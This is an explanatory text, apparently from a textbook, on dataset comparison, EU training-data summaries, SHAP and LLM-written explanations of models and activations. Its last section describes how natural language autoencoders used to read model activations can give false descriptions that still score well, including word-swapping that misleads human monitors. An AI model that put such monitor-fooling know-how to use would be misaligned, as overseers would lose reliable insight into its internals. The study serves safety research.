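Comparing a dataset with another one can show what it lacks, which examples from that dataset alone cannot show. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) presents tools for such comparisons. Some find typical examples and compare how common they are in each dataset, to produce explanations such as "Dataset B contains fewer examples that look like this".

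Another tool starts from the inputs that matter most for prediction in each dataset, then looks for the records whose removal from one dataset would make the two agree as closely as possible. In the fraud data, it might pick out a batch of claims from an office where investigators treated every change of address as suspicious. Babbar and colleagues demonstrate the tools in case studies that include census records, heart signals and breast scans.

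### Automatic descriptions of differences

To compare two large collections of text, a person might have to read hundreds of samples before seeing a pattern. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave this work to language models. One model proposes statements about the difference, and another checks them on more of the data:

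1. A program learns to tell the two collections apart. The texts it classifies most confidently are likely to show the difference clearly.
2. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, reads five texts from each collection and completes a sentence about how one group differs from the other. It does this repeatedly with different texts, some from the most clear-cut cases and some from the whole collection, until it has 60 statements.
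3. The checker, a model called UnifiedQA, reads 400 random pairs of texts for each statement, with one text from each collection. It judges whether the statement fits one text better than the other.
4. The system ranks the statements by how well they separate the collections and reports the top five.

The benefits agency could use this method to compare the written explanations in this year's claims with those in the classifier's training data. If 62% of this year's claims mention more than one employer, compared with 18% of those in the training data, the gap is 44 percentage points.

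Because the checker works with pairs, the system calculates a slightly different score:

Score = ½ × (1 + share of pairs where the statement fits only the new claim − share where it fits only the old claim)

In a random pair, the statement fits only the new claim with probability 0.62 × 0.82 ≈ 0.51, and only the old claim with probability 0.18 × 0.38 ≈ 0.07. The score is therefore 0.72, where 0.5 means no difference. If each statement is either true or false of each text and the checker makes no mistakes, the score equals (1 + gap) / 2, so ranking by score or by gap gives the same order.

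The researchers tested the method on 54 pairs of text collections whose differences people had already described. They judged whether any of the top five statements matched a human description, without knowing which version of the system had written the statements.

| Version | Same meaning | Close meaning | Share of the 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no extra training, no checker | 4 | 0 | 7% |
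| The same, with the checker | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3 trained for the task, with the checker | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3 trained for the task, with the checker | 31 | 10 | 76% |

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest. The benefit of checking is more likely to last, because checking raised the success rate from 7% to 31% without any change to the proposer. Even the best version counted as successful if just one of its five statements was good, so a user would still have had to decide which statement to believe.

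The system also revealed useful facts about well-known datasets, including SUBJ, which researchers had been using to test whether models could recognise subjective writing. It correctly described SUBJ as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries, a difference many recent papers had overlooked. It also showed that models trained on a dataset of text messages always treated links as a sign of spam.

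Later methods, including IntegrAI and the search for side effects by Pope and colleagues, still separate proposing from checking. The toolbox by Babbar and colleagues uses language models to compare text datasets by attributes that people can understand.

Zhong and colleagues also used their system to label groups of similar texts. A company could summarise many chatbot conversations in the same way, by grouping similar ones and describing how each group differs from the rest. Hodoscope does something similar with the actions of AI agents. A label such as "asks about housing benefit" may fit only some of the conversations in its group, so readers also need to know how many it fits.

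### Where automatic descriptions go wrong

The largest difference between two datasets may be unimportant. If the agency has redesigned its form so that every new claim begins with a reference number, the statement "begins with a reference number" has a gap of 100 points and ranks first on the list, even though it may have no bearing on fraud.

A trivial detail can matter, though, if it separates the fraudulent claims from the honest ones in the training data. Suppose investigators retyped the fraudulent claims in capital letters. The classifier might then learn to look for capitals, much as the spam models learned to look for links. Readers can't tell from the size of the gap whether this has happened, so someone has to change the capitals to ordinary letters and run the classifier again.

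Rare groups cause the opposite problem, because the method can miss a difference that matters. Perhaps 2% of this year's claims come from people who have fled violence at home and withhold their address, while the training data contains no such claims. Wrongly suspending a payment could seriously harm these people. But five randomly chosen claims have only about a 10% chance of including one of theirs, so the proposer may never detect the pattern. Even if it does, the difference is only two percentage points and scores 0.51, too low to rank above more common differences. An agency that worries about a particular group should count that group's claims directly.

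A statement may also fit only the texts the proposer read. If three of the five new claims it read mention a dog, the proposer may suggest that new claims are about pets. Zhong and colleagues found that their proposer sometimes based a statement on a single text, and that the checker helped to remove such statements.

The checker's estimates are uncertain too. With 400 independent pairs, the margin of error on the 44-point gap would be about six points. Even if none of the 60 statements described a real difference, the best of them could show a gap of seven or eight points by luck. Testing the statements with the largest gaps on new texts would help rule out luck. It would not correct for an unrepresentative collection, such as one where all the new claims came from August, when seasonal workers are busy.

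### The EU's public summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires every company or organisation that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. These models can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other products. Their training datasets include some of the largest in existence.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the form that providers must fill in. Its main purpose is to help people exercise their legal rights, for example as copyright holders or people whose personal data is in the training set. The Commission also hopes to help companies that build on a model to judge how diverse its data is.

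| Subject | What providers must disclose | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type of content, such as text or images | The exact amount and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | The names of large ones, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether they have licences from rightsholders, and for which types of content | The rightsholders' names |
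| Websites | The names of their crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Individual pages and works |
| Users' data | Whether they used people's interactions with the model or with their other products | The amount |
| AI-generated data | The general-purpose models that produced it, if these are on the market | The amount |
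| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Confidential business details |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

The Commission defends the omissions as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. Open Future, an organisation that had proposed its own version of the template, argues in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission weakened the idea by accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures. The range for text reveals little. In a blog post comparing the early summaries, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard points out that SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top range (over 10 trillion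 tokens) as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Providers of new models have had to publish summaries since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

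Many providers waited until enforcement was close. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four summaries, none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, as well as 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but for which it could not find one.

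*Enforcement day is here!* (2026) describes the contents of the first 39 summaries. It comes from the lab where two of the January study's three authors work. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't specify which version. None named the sites they had crawled themselves, although the template requires a list. The summaries were also hard to find, and some were discovered only by accident.

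OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the space for domain names, it lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Novelists could not tell from this whether OpenAI had crawled their websites. A company that wants to use the model in Estonian would learn that EU languages have "substantial representation", but not how much of the text is in Estonian.

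OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had used people's interactions with GPT-6 Astra, and "yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, listing ChatGPT among them. Both answers may be literally true, since GPT-6 Astra was not yet on the EU market and earlier ChatGPT conversations were with other models. But someone who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train its models on people's chats.

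To compare summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues devised a list of 242 points. An evaluator scores each point 0, 0.5 or 1. Weighted averages, in which important points count more, give one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness on the AI Accountability Lab's website. Most of the highest grades go to smaller companies and open projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus.

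The checklist is good at exposing responses that don't answer the question. In a document for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft responded to a question about public data by stating that it obeys the law on personal information. The document, which may not have been meant as the official summary, received an F for usefulness.

A summary can score well without telling readers much. Bria AI's summary scored 95% for usefulness, but the company trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. The scores are also the researchers' own judgements. In the January study, one researcher scored each summary and another reviewed the scores, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable.

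Blankvoort and colleagues did not test the summaries on their intended readers. Researchers could do this by giving a summary to photographers, ChatGPT users and software companies and asking each group a question relevant to it, such as whether the provider collected pictures from a certain website. Sometimes the right answer would be that the summary does not contain the information, and the researchers could count how many people realised this.

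## Explaining single predictions in ordinary prose

A claimant whose payment has stopped wants to know why the model referred their claim. Neither a description of the training data nor an error rate explains that. Explanations usually start from feature attribution scores, but few claimants or officials can interpret them, so some developers now use a language model to turn the scores into a paragraph.

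### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, whose charts confused many of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues, is one of the most popular feature attribution methods. It borrows a rule from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how partners should share what they earn together. SHAP treats the inputs as the partners and the prediction as what they earn.

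Suppose a simple version of the fraud classifier gives each claim a risk score based on a gap in employment (A) and a recent change of address (B). For one claim, the score is 10 if the model has neither input, 16 with A alone, 12 with B alone and 22 with both. Together the inputs add 12 points, which SHAP divides between them.

Feature A's contribution depends on the order in which features are added. A adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if B is already there. SHAP averages A's contribution over every possible order.

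| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 16 − 10 = 6 | 22 − 16 = 6 |
| B, then A | 22 − 12 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

A therefore gets a share of 8 and B a share of 4. Added to the starting value of 10, they give the score of 22. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

Share of input *i* = the sum, over every group *S* of the other inputs, of [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

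*n* is the number of inputs, *s* is the number in the group *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output given only the inputs in *S*. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*. The second is what *i* adds to the group. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, and A's share is ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8.

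Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other records and averages the results. The starting value is therefore close to the model's average output. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, a model predicts how much electricity a household near Paris will use each week, and the starting value is 177.37 kilowatt-hours. For one week in November 2009, the time of year added 24.03, consumption six weeks earlier took off 13.50, and consumption in the previous week took off 11.75. The six other inputs together took off another 0.70, giving a prediction of 175.44. SHAP shares add up to the prediction even if it is wrong, and in this case the household actually used 208.20.

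### What the numbers do not mean

To find out how correcting a claim would change its score, someone has to run the model on the corrected claim, because the shares do not show this. In the fraud example, A has a share of 8, but removing it from the complete claim would lower the score by 10, from 22 to 12. Removing B instead would lower the score by 6, although B's share is only 4. If the agency investigates every claim that scores 15 or more, only removing A would spare the claimant an investigation.

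A share also does not identify a cause in the world. A large share for the employment gap does not mean that gaps lead people to commit fraud. The old claims may link gaps with fraud only because investigators looked harder at people who had them. Similarly, the model of the Paris household's electricity use may rely on the week number as a stand-in for cold weather. SHAP assigns the share to whichever input the model used, even if the cause is something else.

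The shares also depend on which reference records are used for comparison. An employment gap may get a large share when the records come from office workers and a small one when they come from fruit pickers, most of whom have gaps too. A share calculated for one claim may not hold for another, because the same gap can count for more or less depending on what else is in the record.

Ordinary prose makes these mistakes easier to make. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate the scores in words, from narratives, which link the inputs to the model's decision in a story of cause and effect. "The employment gap added 8 points to the risk score" is a description. A narrative such as "The claimant stopped reporting work and came under suspicion" is a better story, but it makes an accusation that SHAP provides no evidence for.

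### How errors enter the story

Martens, Hinns and colleagues developed an early system for writing such narratives, called XAIstories, which they present in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023). To explain a prediction with SHAP, they send GPT-4 a prompt with four parts:

1. a description of the dataset and what each input means;
2. an account of how SHAP works, with the model's prediction and whether it was correct;
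3. a request for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction, in at most eight sentences, based on the inputs with the largest shares and ending with a summary;
4. a table of every input's value and share.

One of the resulting stories is about a loan applicant whom a model had judged a bad risk. The data listed the applicant's housing as rented, but in GPT-4's story the applicant lives in "their own house". Anyone who compares the story with the data can catch this kind of error.

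Additions are harder to catch. In a story about a student whom a model predicted would fail mathematics, GPT-4 suggested that poor health might be affecting the student's ability to focus. The table contained a health rating and how much it contributed to the prediction, but nothing about concentration. Asking for a "plausible" story is likely to encourage such guesses. Five data scientists who reviewed the stories objected to the assumptions in them, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

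The system also deliberately leaves out smaller shares, though many of them together can outweigh the largest ones. Some lay readers complained that the stories covered too few inputs.

*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a way to automate part of the checking. A second language model extracts the facts from a story, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. For assumptions that can't be checked against the table, the paper explores measures such as perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. But an assumption with low perplexity can still be false. For example, poor health is a common reason for failing an exam, but it may not have affected this student.

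Readers cannot tell from an explanation's fluency whether it is based on the attributions. In an earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (2026), Lukassen's team generated 660 explanations and had language models grade them. Giving the writing models attributions from SHAP or a similar method slightly improved the grade for relevance to experts but no other grade. The writing models produced coherent explanations from the background information alone.

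### Grading the paragraphs automatically

In *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), a component called the Narrator uses GPT-4o only to put an existing explanation into words. It gives the model a short list of inputs with their values and SHAP shares. Given "living area", "2,090 square feet" and "16,382.07", GPT-4o might write that the living space increases the predicted house price by about $16,400. The user supplies a few example paragraphs written by hand to set the style. Zytek explains in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that limiting the model to this task gives it fewer opportunities to introduce inaccuracies.

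The other part, the Grader, is a separate prompt to GPT-4o. It compares each paragraph with the SHAP shares and marks it for accuracy (0 or 1) and completeness (0 to 2). It also marks "fluency", meaning how closely the paragraph matches the user's style, from 0 to 4. A word count determines the mark for conciseness, also from 0 to 4.

Total = 4 × accuracy + 2 × completeness + fluency + conciseness

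Each measure is worth up to 4 points, for a maximum score of 16, though users can change the weights. A company can set the system to hide any paragraph with a low score and show the usual chart instead.

Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy marks on 50 paragraphs that people had labelled, and the Grader's marks matched 96% of the labels. It missed one of the 16 inaccurate paragraphs. However, the researchers had revised the prompt until the Grader matched at least 95% of the labels on these same paragraphs, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Before the revisions, the Grader regularly missed paragraphs that gave the right number but the wrong direction, such as saying that an input raised a price when it had lowered it.

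There was a trade-off between style and accuracy. With no sample paragraphs to imitate, the Narrator scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 0.9 for conciseness. With five handwritten samples, conciseness rose to 3.7 and accuracy fell to 3.1. The highest total score, which included an average of 3.8 for accuracy, came from using one handwritten sample and three that the system had generated. The 3.8 is probably too high, since the paper's breakdown by dataset for its two best settings averages about 3.2. The Grader had also selected the generated samples, so the system was partly tuned to the same Grader that scored it.

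The Grader wrongly deducted some marks. It rejected a paragraph about a mushroom that correctly stated that broad gills and a lack of odour made the model more likely to predict "poisonous". Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o's safety training led it to reject the paragraph because of the subject. The Grader also gave zero for accuracy to every paragraph in one set about malicious PDF files, probably because they contained words such as "larger". The list of SHAP shares does not show what size is normal, and one sample paragraph for that set describes a total size of 7 kilobytes as large.

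A paragraph with full marks could still be unsafe to show to a claimant, because the Grader checks the text against the SHAP shares and cannot detect whether readers will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Zytek and colleagues planned a separate mark for text that was "accurate but misleading", but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. They also suggest that future versions might explain why a pattern makes sense, for example that older houses sell for more because they were built with better materials. SHAP does not provide such reasons, so each explanation would need its own evidence.

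Explingo's evaluation did not include readers. The team presents the paragraphs as a first step towards systems that people can question in conversation, and leaves tests of real decisions for later.

### A test of comprehension

Martens and colleagues tested their stories on people, but most of the evidence consists of opinions. Lay readers found the stories convincing in 93% of cases, and data scientists in 78%. Only 39% of the data scientists felt that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% expected this benefit for a general audience. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which describes a similar tool, also relies on ratings. Its lay participants rated the clarity of SHAP charts at 1.55 on average, and at 3.28 when the charts came with text written for the context.

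The final survey in the XAIstories study asked 68 lay people to imagine that they worked at a bank and to answer four questions about a model's assessments of loan applicants. They answered each question for two different applicants, using a SHAP chart for one and a story for the other.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
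| How would the decision probably change if two inputs rose or fell? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (counted as correct if it matched the model's decision) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The 50-point gain on the summary question is much too large to be chance, but the question favored the stories. GPT-4 had instructions to end each story with a summary, so readers could often match one summary to another. The question about changed inputs is a better test because it is a form of counterfactual simulation. The gain there was 16 points. Martens and colleagues got a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test, which also looks for harm, gives about 0.06. The difference on the third question was not significant.

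The loan question measures only whether people agreed with the model, which may have been wrong. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that lay people can get more from a story than from a SHAP chart, but it is no evidence about the quality of their decisions. Each format was also used for different applicants, some of whom may have been easier to assess.

In the same survey, 72% of participants preferred the stories for speed, but participants took about 11% longer to answer with them. That difference was not statistically significant.

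### How people felt about charts with added text

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel ran a larger experiment in August 2026, which they report in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. Their 128 participants saw charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Some charts used SHAP and others used different methods. Everyone saw all seven charts both with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and half saw the versions with explanations first. After each chart, they rated how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

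With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, a gain of 0.35. Perceived trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, a gain of 0.26 before rounding. Both gains were statistically significant and were larger among people who seldom used explanation tools. However, about a quarter of participants reported less understanding with the text than without it.

The result for trust is less certain than the result for understanding. People who see both versions may notice the contrast and rate the fuller one higher. To rule this out, the researchers compared only the first set of seven charts that each person saw. Perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.40). This comparison uses half the data, so it may have missed a real effect on trust.

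The experiment did not test what participants understood, and the page timings raise doubts about how much they read. Most adults would need around 45 seconds to read the explanation for the circuit board, which is about 190 words long. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on the page with the explanation, including time to enter ratings, and slightly longer on the page without it. Yet this scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points. People may have skimmed the text and found the one line they needed, such as the statement that yellow marks the areas that influenced the model most. Or the text may have worked like a placebo. In a smaller study the previous year, with 63 people and text from GPT-4o, the median time nearly doubled when explanations were present, and the gains in ratings were similar.

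The prompt may also have contributed to the gain in trust. Under it, GPT-5.6 Sol had to end each explanation by describing how the chart helps real users, and to include any accuracy improvements reported in the original studies. Three of the seven explanations contained performance figures, though one of these was unfavourable. Without those three scenarios, trust still rose by 0.22 points.

### Five tasks for language models as readers

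Lukassen and colleagues measured performance directly, but with language models in place of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the electricity model's predictions for 60 weeks. Both then acted as readers, with prompts stating that they had only a limited background in machine learning. They made 2,730 judgements in five experiments, with and without the prose, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In the comparisons below, readers always had the inputs and the SHAP shares, so the prose only restated information they already had.

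| Task | Accuracy without prose | Accuracy with prose | Confidence without and with prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the model's error (four bands) | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81, 3.92 |
| 2. The same task, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) | 3.81, 3.95 (placebo 3.90) |
| 3. Predict whether the output rises, falls or stays similar when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97, 4.00 |
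| 4. Estimate the error for a new week after studying five earlier weeks, with or without prose | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57, 3.57 |
| 5. Judge whether a prediction is reliable: normal weeks | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98, 3.99 |
| 5. Judge whether a prediction is reliable: corrupted weeks | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82, 3.89 |

In the first four tasks, the prose made no significant difference to accuracy, but a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected in two of them. The odds of a correct answer were 1.37 times as high with prose in the third task (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 2.37) and 1.86 times as high in the fourth (0.75 to 4.61).

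The tasks that involved estimating errors may also have been too hard to show much. The model's error was "medium", between 5% and 15%, in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time. That is slightly more often than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 was right with any combination of information. SHAP shares describe how the model reached its prediction, so there is little reason to expect a paragraph about them to show how wrong that prediction was. The third task is a fairer test because the shares do contain clues about how the output will respond to a change.

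Only the second task supports the claim that prose inflates confidence. Confidence in that task was significantly higher with real explanations than with none (p = 0.002). The effect of placebo explanations, which were written for a different week, just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the other four tasks, adding prose had no significant effect on confidence. Real and placebo explanations did not differ significantly, which is consistent with the mere presence of text raising confidence but doesn't prove that it does.

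The most worrying result came from the fifth task, for which the researchers corrupted the records so that consumption in the preceding weeks was absurdly low in cold months and absurdly high in warm ones. They ran the electricity model on these records and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explain the results as usual. Readers recognised 30% of the corrupted cases as unreliable without the prose explanations but only 15% with them, a significant drop. The explanations described the misleading SHAP shares accurately and made the predictions sound sensible.

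Most of this drop came from one reader, DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 5% to 1%, so it was nearly useless at the task either way. The instructions for the writers may also have contributed, because they called for advice on how much confidence to place in each forecast. The writers had the model's usual error figures, which came from normal weeks. Even for the uncorrupted week in November 2009, GPT-4o wrote that the prediction could be trusted to within 25 kilowatt-hours, but it was off by almost 33. Leaving out the advice about confidence might reduce the harm.

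### Whether the two studies conflict

Truss and colleagues found that people feel they understand more when a chart comes with text. Lukassen and colleagues found that two language models performed no better with text, and that one became much worse at spotting bad data. Both findings can be true. For example, a benefits official could feel better informed by a paragraph and trust the referral slightly more, yet be no better at spotting wrong referrals.

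Neither study can establish that this happens. People in the first had no opportunity to show what they knew. The readers in the second could work directly with a table of numbers, which many people find difficult, so they had less to gain from the prose. The comprehension test by Martens and colleagues suggests that lay people do gain something from the translation. Fluent text might also reassure people more easily than it reassures a language model, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect, and then the harm would be greater too.

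Other experiments have measured how well people perform with explanations, and the results are mixed. Truss and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found a benefit on average. They also cite an experiment in which heatmaps helped factory inspectors find faulty circuit boards, raising their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. An inspector can check the highlighted spot for a missing component, but an official who reads that an employment gap raised a score still has to find out whether the gap was innocent. In another experiment they mention, doctors diagnosed scans more accurately with a language model's written explanations. These doctors were compared with others who had no help from a language model, so the suggested diagnosis may have mattered more than the explanation.

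By contrast, Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which people decided less accurately with SHAP or a similar method than with the raw data alone. In another, explanations led people to accept more wrong advice and did not improve the joint results of people and AI. None of these experiments compares the same attributions with and without a paragraph of prose. An agency needs that comparison before it adds such paragraphs to its software.

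An experiment could test this with benefits officials and old claims whose true outcomes are known. Each official would see the model's referrals in one of four ways: alone, with a SHAP chart, with the chart and a paragraph about that claim, or with the chart and a paragraph of the same length about a different claim. Showing each official only one version would avoid the contrast effect that complicates the trust result. The claims should include correct referrals, mistaken referrals, and some with corrupted records, such as an employment gap that begins before the claimant was born.

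The officials would decide what to do with each claim, predict what the model would do if one entry changed, and mark any referral they thought unreliable. After these tasks, they would rate their understanding and confidence. The mismatched paragraph would be the placebo. If both paragraphs raised confidence and neither improved decisions, the agency would do better to leave them out. The study would need about 350 officials in each group to detect an improvement from 60% to 70% correct decisions if each official judged one claim, and fewer if each judged several.

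## Describing a model's internal workings in words

A paragraph based on SHAP describes how much each input counted towards a prediction, but not how the model used the inputs to reach it. Finding that out requires examining the numbers the model computes between input and output. Very few people can interpret those numbers, so researchers have begun using language models to describe them.

### Activations

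A language model splits a text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises these lists in a series of stages called layers. Specialists call the intermediate numbers activations. A model's parameters stay the same after training, but the model computes new activations for every text.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers, called activations, at each layer. A 15-token sentence produces about 138,000 activations (12 × 15 × 768), and current models produce far more. Munigety (2026) points out in *From Correlation to Cause* that recording activations is trivial, but that nobody can reliably read them the way people read sentences.

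Specialists turn activations into charts, such as heatmaps or graphs of which internal patterns influence which others. Readers have to know what the method measures and what the colours and lines stand for. Data scientists misread charts of much simpler models, so most developers and testers would be unlikely to read these correctly.

Even an expert can read too much into a pattern. Munigety studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Fifteen internal features responded strongly to particular names and looked like the source of the answer. With all fifteen switched off, the model still completed 98% of test sentences correctly.

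### ELIA's commentary on three kinds of chart

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, present a web application that adds written commentary to such charts. ELIA analyses OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in three ways:

1. A heatmap shows how much each token of the prompt influenced each token of the output.
2. A map compares the prompt's activations with the average activations for 120 kinds of instruction, such as naming a capital city or detecting spam.
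3. A graph re-expresses the activations as a smaller set of labelled features and traces how these lead, layer by layer, to the output.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the heatmap highlights "France", the map places the prompt near other questions about capitals, and the graph shows geography features becoming active in the later layers. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, which can process images as well as text, receives each chart with a short list of the main numbers and writes the commentary.

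Qwen then lists the claims in its own text, and ELIA checks each one. A program compares claims about numbers with the data behind the chart. The share of claims that passed ranged from 86.8% for one type of heatmap to 100% for two types of commentary on the map.

| Analysis | Claims that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 181 of 204 | 89% |
| Map of instructions | 150 of 155 | 97% |
| Graphs | 297 of 308 | 96% |

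The check is weaker for abstract claims because Qwen judges them itself, though fixed rules limit its answers. In one case, the commentary stated that high activation suggested strong confidence in the output. Qwen passed this claim on the grounds that late layers generally combine information to produce the output. That is a general belief about language models and is not evidence of how confident OLMo was. ELIA could have tested the claim by looking up the probability OLMo assigned to its answer.

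### What the study of 18 students can show

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each kind of analysis. Students who were new to language models scored 0.95 on average, those with some experience 0.98, and the most experienced 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the commentary helped novices catch up.

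With only 18 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have mattered a great deal. The questions were also too easy to show much of a difference, since a score of 0.95 is about eight and a half right answers out of nine. The experienced students might have understood the charts far better and still not scored much higher.

Even proof that novices and experts did equally well would not show that the commentary was the reason. The questions may have been easy enough to answer from the charts alone. Every student had the commentary, and the study reports no comparison group without it. Students also often asked the person running the session for help, which could have raised the novices' scores.

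The ratings are more useful for judging the design of the charts. Students found the three-dimensional map very clear, but the heatmap got the lowest median rating for ease of use (3 out of 5), even with commentary attached.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

ELIA's commentary depends on charts that specialists designed in advance, so it can only describe what those charts measure. A natural language autoencoder goes straight from activations to text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It uses two modified copies of the model under study: a verbalizer, which writes descriptions, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from a description. Training repeats these steps many times:

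1. A program runs the original model on some text and records its activation for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives this list of numbers in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor receives only those passages and produces a list of numbers of the same length.
4. The program measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original.
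5. It adjusts the reconstructor to bring its next attempt closer, and adjusts the verbalizer to make descriptions that led to close matches more likely.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is called the loss:

Loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

*h* is the original activation, *z* is the description, and *R*(*z*) is the activation rebuilt from it. The double bars and the square mean that the program subtracts each number in the rebuilt activation from the matching number in the original, squares the differences and adds up the squares. If the activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produced (0.8, 0.6), the result would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

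Researchers usually report the share of variation that the reconstruction captures:

Share captured = 1 − loss / average squared distance of the activations from their mean

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect match. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable because both copies are first trained on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to read a piece of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. In some early experiments without this initial training, the descriptions became garbled while the match kept improving.

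### Why a false description can score well

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of a text that identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of a performer named Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder's description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then offered two other wrong names. But it correctly conveyed that the sentence reveals someone's real name and is about to end or continue. If most of the activation represents that kind of sentence, the reconstructor can closely match the activation whatever name the description contains.

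The problem would remain even with a perfect match. A verbalizer could always write "refused" where it should write "agreed", and the reverse, while the reconstructor learned to swap the words back. The loss would be the same as for a pair that used the words correctly, but human readers would be misled. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no score based on reconstruction can guarantee that a reader who takes the words at face value will learn the truth.

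In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) had Claude write false summaries for the preliminary stage, then trained an autoencoder on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the usual way. They compared it with an autoencoder that started from ordinary summaries.

| Summaries in the preliminary stage | Share of variation captured | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
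| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

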